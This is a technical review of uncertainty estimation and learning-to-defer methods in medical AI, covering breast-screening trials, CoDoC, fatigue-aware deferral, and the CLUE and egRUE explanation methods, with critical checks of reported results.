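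In the 2025 study, the AI would have decided 38% of examinations alone, leaving 62% for radiologists to read. Detection and recall would have been almost the same as under ordinary double reading, with 6.6 cancers found per 1,000 women instead of 6.7, and 23.6 women recalled per 1,000 instead of 23.9. Verboom's team also tried a scheme without the measure of doubt, in which radiologists read the examinations with the highest AI scores. To keep detection and recall similar, radiologists would have had to read 91.1% of examinations. Part of the difference may be because the main scheme let the AI recall women on its own.

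The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on examinations where its predictions were certain and 0.87 where they were uncertain. Cancer was about equally common in the two groups, so the certain predictions were not concentrated among healthy women. But the 0.96 is based on only about 77 cancers, a number calculated from that group's size and cancer rate.

RSNA reports one cancer found at screening that the AI would have confidently missed. The patient was 52, and the two original radiologists had disagreed about her mammogram. Calcium deposits turned out to be ductal carcinoma in situ. The entropy of the AI's prediction was 0.57, which corresponds to a malignancy probability of 13% to 14% for the most suspicious area. That is high for a confident decision not to recall someone, though the network's probabilities may not be calibrated.

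Entropy is the same for a 14% chance of cancer as for an 86% chance, although missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman. A separate, stricter limit for clearing examinations could account for this. According to AJMC, Verboom's team suggested another restriction, in which the AI would decide alone only when the score was low and the certainty high, and radiologists would read everything else. That would include the recalls that the AI would otherwise make alone, which were 19% of all recalls.

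Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain score. Dense tissue is more common in younger women, and it makes tumours harder to see because both look white on a mammogram. This probably explains much of the uncertainty, though the study did not explain each deferred case. Allegretto reported in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that, according to Verboom, radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about. Deferring these cases still made sense, because radiologists caught more of the cancers in this group than the AI did at the same rate of false alarms.

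### Trials published in 2026

A Spanish trial tested what PRAIM had only calculated. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the trial in Nature Medicine in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the results. The trial assessed 31,301 women in Córdoba in two ways. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, the Transpara software gave each examination a risk level from 1 to 10. It classed examinations at levels 1 to 7 as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

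The AI strategy left 63.6% of examinations (19,917) unread. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 under the standard strategy. But it raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, an increase larger than the trial's limit for treating the two strategies as equivalent.

The AI strategy found 54 cancers that the standard one missed, and missed 24 that the standard one found. Eleven of those 24 were among the unread examinations. During the trial, radiologists also read every examination in the standard way, which protected the women, but a programme using only the AI strategy would not have this protection. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from the maker of Transpara, compares the 54 extra cancers with only these 11, leaving out the other 13 that the AI strategy missed. It also notes that in the standard strategy most of the 11 were detected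 by only one of the two radiologists, so they were probably hard to see.

All 54 extra detections came from examinations that radiologists read with AI support, and a programme could offer that support while still reading every examination. The benefit of leaving examinations unread was 39,834 fewer readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers missed. At PRAIM's mean of 39 seconds for an examination tagged normal, this saved about 39 hours of reading per missed cancer.

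Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, which combine X-rays from several angles to show the breast in layers. That works out to about one missed cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations, compared with about one per 5,400 unread ordinary mammograms. The mammogram rate is based on only two cancers, but it is close to PRAIM's rate across both groups, one cancer per 5,800 examinations tagged normal.

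The Spanish researchers said programmes would need automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before leaving examinations unread by radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. When the trial was published, Transpara had neither US clearance nor European certification for use without a radiologist.

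The Swedish MASAI trial provides stronger evidence on missed cancers, but it tested a more cautious scheme. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination, and the AI also marked suspicious areas (Lund University). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this scheme or to standard double reading. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include cancers that screening missed, occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). The AI scheme was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but the trial did not establish that it was better. The AI scheme detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, with the same specificity (epocrates).

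The GEMINI study in Scotland used AI as a check after normal double reading. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women whom the radiologists had not recalled. A further review led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer per 122 flags. PRAIM's safety net found one cancer per 11 warnings shown, but its threshold was stricter and its warnings could appear after a single radiologist's reading, when more cancers remained to be found.

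In GEMINI, 63% of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less. In more than half of the cases where reviewers decided against a recall, the reason was that they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms. The study also simulated using the AI as the second reader when it and the first radiologist agreed that a woman did not need a recall. Combined with the extra check, this could reduce the number of readings by up to 31% and find 10.4% more cancers.

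Thresholds set on old data may not suit a new setting. GEMINI's AI flagged 14.6% of women for recall, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because the mammography software had changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's researchers found a similar problem when they ran their AI live in the British screening programme, and had to recalibrate its thresholds.

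Human review can also overturn the AI's correct decisions. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covers 45,602 women at two centres. When the AI and a radiologist disagreed, human arbitrators overruled the AI on some women who did have cancer. The study suggests giving arbitrators the AI's confidence and a clearer explanation of its output.

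## CoDoC, which learns when to believe the AI and when the clinician

Handing a doubtful case to a clinician helps only if the clinician is likely to do better on it than the AI. The AI's confidence score alone cannot show this, because it contains no information about the clinician. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google researchers published in Nature Medicine in 2023, uses past cases to find the range of AI scores where clinicians do better than the AI. It defers cases in that range and leaves the rest to the AI.

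### The rule for learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the term "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. They give the example of a classifier that often misses melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the classifier should keep its prediction, even if uncertain. It should defer more readily to the doctor on illnesses the doctor knows well.

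Mozannar and Sontag give the general rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If every mistake costs the same and consulting the expert is free, the system should defer on input x whenever

P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(most likely class | x)

The right-hand side is the competency of the best possible classifier. Even a prediction with a competency of 0.95 should therefore go to an expert who would be right with probability 0.97.

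Ordinary training data contains only inputs and true labels, so it can't show when the expert makes mistakes. Learning to defer also needs a record of the expert's decisions on a sample of inputs. Madras and colleagues suggest these decisions could come from many people, because people's decisions tend to follow common patterns. They found real records hard to obtain and used partly simulated ones.

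The simplest way to choose between a classifier and an expert is to train the classifier, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and use whichever is more likely to be right on each case. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste a simple classifier's limited capacity. Suppose an expert reads scans from one hospital perfectly but struggles with scans from another. A classifier trained on scans from both may do poorly on each. It would be more useful if it specialised in the scans the expert finds hard.

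Their own method trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. It adds "defer" as an extra output alongside the classes and applies softmax to all of them. With q standing for the resulting probabilities, the loss on one training case is:

loss = −log q(true class) − log q(defer) if the expert was right

loss = −log q(true class) if the expert was wrong

With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss reproduces the general rule. If the most likely class has a probability of 0.70 and the expert is right with a probability of 0.80, the output for that class is 0.70/1.80 = 0.39 and the output for "defer" is 0.80/1.80 = 0.44, so the case goes to the expert.

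### How CoDoC chooses which cases to defer

Hospitals often cannot retrain a diagnostic AI, because regulations or the manufacturer prevent changes to it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, therefore designed CoDoC as an addition to an existing AI. For each past case it needs three pieces of information:

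- the AI's score, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease);
- the clinician's decision, made without the AI;
- the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy.

CoDoC does not need the medical images, and a few hundred cases are typically enough to train it (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

These cases form a tuning set, separate from the AI's training data. The developers first fix the AI's operating point, the score above which it predicts disease. CoDoC then estimates how the scores are distributed among four groups of patients: ill patients the clinician flagged, ill patients the clinician cleared, healthy patients the clinician flagged and healthy patients the clinician cleared. From these distributions it calculates the clinician's advantage at each score:

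advantage = λ × (extra ill patients caught) + (1 − λ) × (extra healthy patients cleared)

"Extra" means the clinician's number minus the AI's. The first difference is a share of all ill patients, and the second is a share of all healthy patients. The weight λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much catching disease matters compared with avoiding false alarms. CoDoC defers to the clinician at the scores where the advantage is positive.

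Few cases have exactly the same score, so the raw advantage jumps from one case to the next. CoDoC smooths the distributions by spreading each case over nearby scores, and uses separate validation cases to decide how much to smooth. This smoothing is the main difference from the decision referral scheme of Leibig and colleagues, which also took radiologists' results into account but searched directly for the best pair of thresholds. Many pairs can do equally well on a small tuning set but differently on new patients. The two methods gave almost the same results with large tuning sets, but CoDoC did better on a US collection with only 26 cancers for tuning.

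### A worked example

Suppose a tuning set has 900 healthy patients and 100 ill ones, and the AI predicts disease at scores of 0.6 or above. The table uses three score bands instead of a smooth curve, and all the counts are invented.

| AI score | Patients | AI is right about | Clinician is right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 600 healthy, 5 ill | 600 healthy, 0 ill (99%) | 570 healthy, 3 ill (95%) |
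| 0.2 to 0.6 | 250 healthy, 25 ill | 250 healthy, 0 ill (91%) | 240 healthy, 20 ill (95%) |
| 0.6 or above | 50 healthy, 70 ill | 0 healthy, 70 ill (58%) | 10 healthy, 56 ill (55%) |

Deferring the middle band to the clinician catches 20 more of the 100 ill patients but clears 10 fewer of the 900 healthy ones. With λ at 0.5, the advantage of deferring is 0.5 × 20% − 0.5 × 1.1% = 9.4 percentage points. The advantage is −0.2 points in the lowest band and −6.4 in the highest, so CoDoC would defer only the middle band.

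A rule that deferred to the clinician whenever the AI's competency was below 90% would instead defer cases in the top band, where the AI is right only 58% of the time but the clinician is right even less often.

| Who decides | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Cases read by clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Clinician alone | 21 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Clinician for the middle band | 10 | 60 | 275 |
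| Clinician for the top band | 44 | 40 | 120 |

Deferring the top band leads to 84 mistakes, more than the AI makes alone. Deferring the middle band leads to 70.

The choice of λ can greatly change the workload. At λ = 0.6, the advantage in the lowest band becomes positive, so the clinician would read another 605 cases, catching three more ill patients but raising 30 more false alarms. Developers can add a penalty for each deferral to prevent this.

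### Results on mammograms

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past examinations from England and the United States. Each cell gives sensitivity (the share of cancers caught), followed by specificity (the share of women without cancer who were cleared).

| Examinations | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK screening, deferring to double reading | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
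| US academic hospital | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| US community screening centre | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% | 50.0%, 91.2% |

The UK data covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. Sensitivity looks low because the cancers counted include some that appeared long after the examination. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, in which a third reader may settle disagreements, without missing more cancers. The specificities in their table imply a reduction closer to 20%, from 3.9% of women without cancer to 3.1%. Recalls would have fallen from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and clinicians' workload by 66%, from 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7.

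CoDoC with a single reader used only 0.15 readings per woman. Its specificity was slightly higher than that of double reading, at 96.5%, but its sensitivity was 64.4% instead of 67.6%, which amounts to about 13 more missed cancers. The researchers' further claim that it is more accurate than double reading is therefore hard to accept.

At the US academic hospital, CoDoC cut false positives by about 40% and readings by 53% compared with a single radiologist. The AI came from a different developer, which suggests the method does not depend on Google's own model. However, the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the difference in sensitivity between CoDoC and the AI represents about three women.

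At the community centre, CoDoC was tested on a population the AI had not been trained on. The AI did worse there than in England, but after tuning on local cases, CoDoC beat both the AI and the radiologists, with 55% fewer readings. Tuning on as few as 40 local cases brought some improvement. In *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) also report a test on lung scans, in which CoDoC reduced false positives by 11% and clinicians' work by 93%.

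### Two tuberculosis systems that deferral could not improve

In Dhaka, Bangladesh, 23,954 people had a chest X-ray and a laboratory sputum test for tuberculosis. Clinics can save money by using the X-ray to decide who needs the sputum test. Dvijotham and colleagues used half the cases to tune CoDoC for each of five commercial AI systems, and the other half to test it. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

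| AI system | AI alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer 1 | 90.9%, 65.6% | 90.5%, 68.3% |
| Manufacturer 2 | 89.5%, 62.5% | 89.3%, 64.2% |
| Manufacturer 3 | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Manufacturer 4 | 91.9%, 67.9% | 90.6%, 70.8% |
| Manufacturer 5 | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

For the first three systems, CoDoC cut false positives by roughly 5% to 15% with almost the same sensitivity, but this could require a lot of work from radiologists. With manufacturer 2, they would read about 270 of every 1,000 X-rays to avoid at most 17 unnecessary sputum tests, while about the same number of readings with manufacturer 3 would avoid up to 50.

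The last two systems lost more sensitivity than they gained in specificity. An AI can usually make that trade without a radiologist, by raising the score at which it predicts disease. To see whether a better deferral rule existed, the researchers allowed up to ten deferral ranges and tuned them on the test cases. This shows the most that any rule based on the score could achieve, though it isn't a fair test of performance. Even then, the results were barely better than the AI alone, so more data or better tuning would not have helped.

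These were the two most accurate systems, but their accuracy is only part of the explanation. Suppose 100 X-rays have the same score, and the AI is right about 60 of them and the radiologist about 55. The radiologist might be right about 30 of the 40 that the AI gets wrong, so a perfect choice between them would give 90 correct answers. But a rule based only on the score must treat all 100 X-rays alike, and deferring them would replace 60 correct answers with 55. Deferral therefore works only if the clinician and the AI make different mistakes and a signal shows which cases those are. A hospital can run the same upper-limit test on its own records before adopting such a system.

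### What the score leaves out

The score CoDoC uses contains little information about the patient. Among women over 70 in the UK data, the AI had a much lower specificity than the first reader. CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred more of these women because more of their scores fell in the deferral range. This recovered much of the lost specificity but did not outperform the reader. A rule that used the patient's age could have deferred more of them. CoDoC also does not explain to clinicians why they have received a case.

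All these results come from simulations on past cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical" and note that nobody used CoDoC in a real clinical setting. The simulations assume that clinicians would read the remaining cases as before, as does PRAIM's calculation that leaves out the examinations tagged normal.

CoDoC also learns about clinicians as a group. In the UK data, it improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader, including those whose decisions were not in the tuning set. This suggests that it can still help when staff change, but it does not show what happens when one person's accuracy changes during the day.

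### Clinicians who get tired

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists reading mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If an AI had a specificity of 78% on the same cases and the same sensitivity as the radiologists, deferring to them would help early in the morning and do harm by the end of it, and a fixed deferral range cannot adapt to this change.

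Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick trained a deferral rule that also uses the time and whether the expert's recent answers were correct. They tested it on small photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real people labelling images. For one person whose accuracy fell sharply late in the session, the system's overall accuracy was 93.7% with this rule and 90.4% with an ordinary one. Replaying that person's actual answers gave a similar gain of 3.8 percentage points. For another person, the gain was only 0.8 points and could have been due to chance.

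Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue. Removing all feedback about recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but the system receives feedback only on cases it defers to the expert. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect when the radiologist has recovered. The researchers warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers.

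The rule also raised the average AUROC on chest X-rays, from 0.792 to 0.836. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers used a simulated radiologist and exaggerated its fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) also models how deferral affects fatigue. In its simulation, an expert improves during a short warm-up and then gets worse with each additional case, while cases the AI handles cause no fatigue. The best decision on one case therefore depends on the cases still to come. It may be worth having the AI handle a case that the expert would read slightly better, so that the expert is less tired when a much harder one arrives. The method learned to make this trade-off within a limit on the expert's workload and was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage. The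 simulation does not let the expert recover during a session, so it leaves out the benefit of a break.

### Several experts and scarce records

When a case could go to several recipients, the system can choose the one with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a mistake counts as a loss of 100, consulting a general practitioner adds 2, and consulting a specialist adds 10. The expected loss is 10 for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, 7 for a general practitioner who is right 95% of the time, and 11 for a specialist who is right 99% of the time. The general practitioner should get the case, although the specialist is more accurate. Mao develops methods for training systems to make this kind of choice, including when the experts are larger AI models.

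Later work relaxes the assumption that the experts and their information are fixed. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts whose availability and reliability change over time, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers choosing what information to give the expert along with the case. Records of human decisions remain a bottleneck, and *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses this by learning from a few examples.

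Such records are scarce. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) found only one suitable public dataset in which radiologists had read the same images with and without AI help. It had 324 chest X-rays, and different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers had to combine their answers into one average reader. They call their study the first to test learning to defer on medical images with real human readings, but CoDoC had already used real clinicians' decisions.

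The AI was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better than the AI alone, at 92.0%. When the system could also choose a radiologist with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and it deferred 38% of decisions. This suggests that an AI opinion helps on some cases and misleads on others, so a system should learn when to show it.

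The size of the improvement needs confirmation on more data. The best version did not use the image, and it did equally well when its only input was the condition being assessed, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. It was therefore learning which reader did best for each condition, not judging individual patients. The researchers also found gains on two larger datasets, but there they simulated both the AI and its effect on the radiologists.

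### Towards a prospective test

The Spanish screening trial is the closest prospective evidence. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* quotes the researchers as saying it shows the "feasibility of a partially automated AI workflow". But the trial used a fixed risk level to decide which examinations to leave unread, and did not estimate whether a radiologist would do better on each one.

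A hospital could start with a silent trial, which the 2026 review *TRIAGE* describes as running an AI during normal care without showing clinicians its predictions. For CoDoC, this would record AI scores alongside independent clinical decisions. After adding the diagnoses, the hospital could check whether the deferral range still suited its current patients and staff. To test how clinicians behave when they receive only the deferred cases, the hospital would have to let CoDoC route cases.

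## CLUE and egRUE, which name the features that make a model uncertain

CoDoC sends a doubtful case to a clinician without giving a reason. CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) and egRUE (Expected Gradients Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate) trace a model's uncertainty to particular features of the input, such as a patient's smoking habit or a stroke in a handwritten digit. CLUE produces a slightly changed version of the input on which the model would be confident. egRUE calculates an uncertainty score and divides it among the features.

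### Why explain the doubt

Most explanation methods show which features led to a prediction. SHAP, one of the most popular, estimates how much each feature contributed to the model's output. For example, it might attribute a confident rejection of a loan application mostly to missed payments. If the model is only 51% sure, SHAP still gives reasons for the rejection, although approval is almost as likely to be right.

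*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) points out that an uncertain prediction may depend on accidents of training, such as a network's random starting values, and that an explanation of the prediction then reflects those accidents too. SHAP also requires the user to choose which class to explain, which is awkward when two are nearly tied. It can only weigh features that are present, but the uncertainty may come from something missing, such as part of a stroke in a digit.

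Later experiments support part of this argument. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed inputs slightly and measured how much the SHAP explanation moved. They used ten small datasets and three measures of how ambiguous each input was. In 27 of the 30 combinations, explanations were less stable for more ambiguous inputs, though the correlations were mostly modest. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The range of plausible SHAP values was wider when the top two classes were close. An unstable explanation can still accurately describe an unstable model, but users can't rely on it much.

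Zhu and colleagues recommend withholding explanations when the model lacks data. In a dataset of glass samples, SHAP attributed the prediction for the most unfamiliar sample mainly to its barium content and refractive index. The sample was an outlier on both measurements, so the model had little basis for its prediction. They suggest instead telling the user that the model lacks training on such inputs.

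### How CLUE finds an explanation

Antorán and colleagues designed CLUE mainly for Bayesian neural networks. Such a network keeps many sets of weights that fit the training data (100 or 300 in their experiments) and averages their predictions. If the sets disagree about an input, the network probably needs more data. If each set spreads probability across several classes, the input is ambiguous. CLUE can explain either kind of uncertainty or the total, which is measured by entropy for classifiers.

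CLUE looks for an input that is close to the original but leaves the model less uncertain. It minimises:

loss = uncertainty(new input) + λ × distance(new input, original input)

The distance is the sum of the changes to all the features, which favours changing only a few. A larger λ (lambda) keeps the new input closer to the original but leaves more uncertainty.

Reducing the loss by changing the input directly works badly on images, though it is the simplest method. Antorán and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that most reduced the uncertainty. The network became confident, but the picture looked like a digit covered in noise, and some pixels that are always black in real digits had changed. The network had not been trained on such pictures, so its confidence on them did not explain anything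 about the original.

CLUE avoids this by using a variational autoencoder, a generative model that can create new inputs as well as copy existing ones. Its encoder turns a digit into 20 numbers, and its decoder turns any such list into a picture. The space of possible lists is the latent space. Since the decoder has learned from real examples, most lists near that of a real digit produce something that looks like a digit. The search has four steps:

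1. Encode the original input as a list of numbers.
2. Decode the list and calculate the loss for the result.
3. Adjust the numbers in the direction that reduces the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to 35 times, and show the user how the final version differs from the original.

CLUE's explanation depends on the quality of its autoencoder. A weak autoencoder cannot reproduce unusual strokes, so it smooths them away before the search begins. CLUE then highlights whatever the autoencoder failed to copy, whether or not those features made the classifier uncertain. PaRCE uses such copying errors as its sign that an input is unfamiliar, but in CLUE they distort the explanation.

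### An example from court records

COMPAS is a dataset of US defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. Antorán and colleagues chose one defendant for whom the model's prediction was uncertain and ran CLUE several times from slightly different starting points. The table shows the original record and four results. Two other features stayed the same in all of them.

| Version | Charge | Prior convictions | Sex | Age | Race | Model confident? |
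|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | felony | 1 | female | over 45 | African-American | no |
| A | misdemeanour | 0 | female | over 45 | African-American | yes |
| B | misdemeanour | 0 | male | 25–45 | African-American | yes |
| C | felony | 1 | male | 25–45 | African-American | yes |
| D | felony | 1 | female | 25–45 | Asian | no |

For example, suppose the original record has an entropy of 0.60 and each changed feature adds 0.10 to the loss. If version A changes two features and lowers the entropy to 0.15, its loss is 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. If version B changes four features and lowers the entropy to 0.10, its loss is 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50, so CLUE would choose A. If each changed feature added 0.30 instead, A's loss would be 0.75, more than the 0.60 for leaving the record unchanged, and CLUE would suggest no changes.

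The results show that the model is uncertain about this combination of charge, record, sex and age. A data scientist could check whether the training data contains enough women over 45 with a felony charge and one earlier conviction. The results do not show how to make the prediction about this woman more reliable. Version C describes a younger man, and the model's confidence about him is not evidence about her. CLUE also does not identify cause and effect, so version A does not mean that a lesser charge would change her behaviour.

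### A test with known uncertainty

The true uncertainty of an input is unknown in real data, so it is hard to check whether changing an input removes real ambiguity or just exploits a weakness in the network. Antorán and colleagues therefore trained a separate generative model on each of five real datasets and treated it as the truth. They drew artificial data from it, trained a new network on that data and explained the network's uncertain predictions. They could then use the generative model to check whether each change reduced the true ambiguity or the network's error.

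CLUE was compared with two other methods. The linear method takes one step in the direction that most reduces uncertainty, and the masking method replaces selected features with values predicted from the other features. Each method received a combined score, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), for how much uncertainty it removed and how little it changed the input. On the digits, CLUE scored 0.26 for uncertainty due to lack of data and 0.27 for uncertainty due to ambiguity. The masking method scored 0.38 and 0.50, and the linear method scored 0.66 and 0.68. On records of law students, which have only four features, the masking method scored better than CLUE for both kinds of uncertainty.

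Across the ten tests, CLUE and masking each won four, the linear method won one, and one was a tie. CLUE did better when the score rewarded staying close to realistic data instead of making small changes. Antorán and colleagues say CLUE was best on this score in eight of the ten tests, but their table shows six wins and a tie. Its advantage is clearest for inputs with many features, where arbitrary changes are most likely to produce an unrealistic input.

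### Can people predict when the model will be certain?

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether CLUE helps people understand a model. Each question showed participants one record the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then asked them to predict whether it would be certain about a third. In one question, the model was uncertain about a white man under 25 who had reoffended before and had one earlier conviction. It was certain about an African-American man, also under 25, who had not reoffended before and had no earlier convictions. The third record matched the second except that the man was Hispanic.

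The participants were graduate students in machine learning, ten for each of four versions of the survey. The versions differed only in the source of the record that the model was certain about. Each had 18 questions, half about defendants and half about law students.

| Source of the certain record | All questions | Model was certain | Model was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.22% | 71% | 96% |
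| Chosen by a person | 62.22% | 38% | 93% |
| Chosen at random | 61.67% | 31% | 100% |
| Linear method | 52.78% | 21% | 93% |

Almost all of CLUE's advantage came from questions where the model was certain. The other groups called most new records uncertain, so they were right whenever the model was uncertain. The percentages imply that the model was certain in 10 of the 18 questions, so someone who answered "certain" every time would have scored 55.6%, more than the group with the linear method.

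The differences are large for such a small study, but their exact reliability is unclear because the statistical test assumed independent answers, and 18 answers from one student are not independent. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that their design may violate this assumption, but consider the results strong enough to hold even if it does.

In a smaller study, the researchers created a known cause of uncertainty by removing from the training data many sevens with a dash through the stem and many fours with a closed top. This made the network uncertain when it saw such digits. Five students saw example digits labelled certain or uncertain, and another five also saw CLUE's changes to the uncertain ones. The first group correctly predicted the network's certainty on 67% of new digits and the second on 88%.

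Both studies measured how well participants understood the model. Neither asked participants to decide whether a defendant would reoffend or to identify a digit, so the studies do not show that CLUE leads to better decisions. Predicting a model's certainty is useful to someone looking for gaps in its training data, but a judge or doctor can read the uncertainty score instead.

### Several explanations for one input

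A single explanation can mislead when others are just as good. *δ-CLUE* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) searches from many starting points and keeps every version that the model classifies confidently and that lies within a distance δ (delta) of the original in latent space. A seven that the model is uncertain about may be close to both a clear seven and a clear nine, which shows which digits the model is uncertain between. For a loan applicant, one version might change the person's age and another the size of the loan, and the applicant can act only on the loan size.

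Many of these results are nearly the same, so a later version, ∇-CLUE, searches for a set of explanations together and rewards differences between them. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) describes ∇-CLUE and a faster method, GLAM-CLUE, which learns a single shift in latent space for a whole group of inputs, such as all the fours that the model is uncertain about. After about 18 seconds of training, GLAM-CLUE took 0.024 seconds per digit, compared with 4.68 for CLUE. The shared shift shows what the inputs in a group have in common, but it may miss what is unusual about any one of them.

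Ley and colleagues did not test these variants on people. CLUE can also fail to find a version of the input that the model is confident about. This left gaps in CLUE's results when *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared it with other methods on nine datasets.

### How egRUE divides the doubt among features

Most newer methods divide the uncertainty among the features instead of producing a changed input, according to Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, 2026). Wang, Duell and colleagues built one such method, egRUE, by adding a decoder to an ordinary classifier (*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, 2026). The classifier's first layers compress a patient's record into a few numbers, which the remaining layers use to make a prediction. The decoder reconstructs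 the record from the same numbers. As in PaRCE, a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar input.

An earlier version, RUE, simply added up the reconstruction errors of all the features. But a feature that the classifier hardly uses should not make its prediction much less reliable. egRUE therefore multiplies each feature's error by its importance to the prediction:

egRUE score = Σ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| × wⱼ, summed over all features j

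Here xⱼ is the feature's value, x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt value and wⱼ is the feature's importance. egRUE calculates wⱼ by comparing the patient with a sample of training patients. For each one, it multiplies the difference in the feature by how strongly the classifier's output responds to that feature, then averages the results. It takes the absolute values of these averages and scales them so that the weights add up to 1.

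The table gives an invented example for a diabetes classifier with three features.

| Feature | Reconstruction error | Importance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Height | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Age | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The egRUE score is 0.57, and blood sugar accounts for about three-quarters of it. Height would have contributed most to the RUE score because it is the hardest feature to reconstruct, but it has little effect on the prediction.

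Wang and colleagues give a real example from a lung cancer classifier, which wrongly predicted cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but had a good diet. The prediction had an uncertainty of 0.916. "Smoker" contributed 0.48 of this, sex 0.24 and alcohol 0.11. An oncologist said that a yes-or-no answer about smoking was not enough, and that doctors would need to know how much he smoked.

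That useful suggestion came from the oncologist. egRUE showed only that "smoker" was important to the prediction and hard to rebuild from the classifier's summary of this patient. The cause might equally be that few smokers in the data resembled him in other ways. Asking how much he smokes is sensible in either case, although this classifier would need retraining to use the answer.

### egRUE compared with entropy

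Entropy needs only the classifier's own probabilities, while egRUE needs an extra network. To help judge whether that network is worthwhile, the table compares the two methods' AUROCs for separating correct predictions from wrong ones and familiar retinal scans from unfamiliar images.

| Test | Entropy | egRUE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions, lung cancer | 0.814 | 0.835 |
| Wrong predictions, colorectal cancer | 0.812 | 0.812 |
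| Scans of the same conditions from another collection | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| Scans of other conditions | 0.386 | 0.977 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.826 | 1.000 |

On patient records, egRUE had little or no advantage. The lung cancer difference of 0.021 is small compared with egRUE's standard deviation of 0.101 across repeated runs. On colorectal cancer, entropy also tracked the size of the classifier's errors more closely, with a correlation of 0.703 versus 0.602.

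egRUE was far better on unfamiliar images. It also had the highest AUROC for finding wrong predictions on retinal scans, at 0.786, compared with 0.757 for the next best score. But the test set combined 1,000 ordinary scans with 618 from another collection, which favours a score that detects unfamiliar images.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a classifier's error lies between two fixed multiples of its egRUE score. The proof assumes that every layer is linear and reversible. Practical neural networks normally have nonlinear layers and discard information as they compress an input, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

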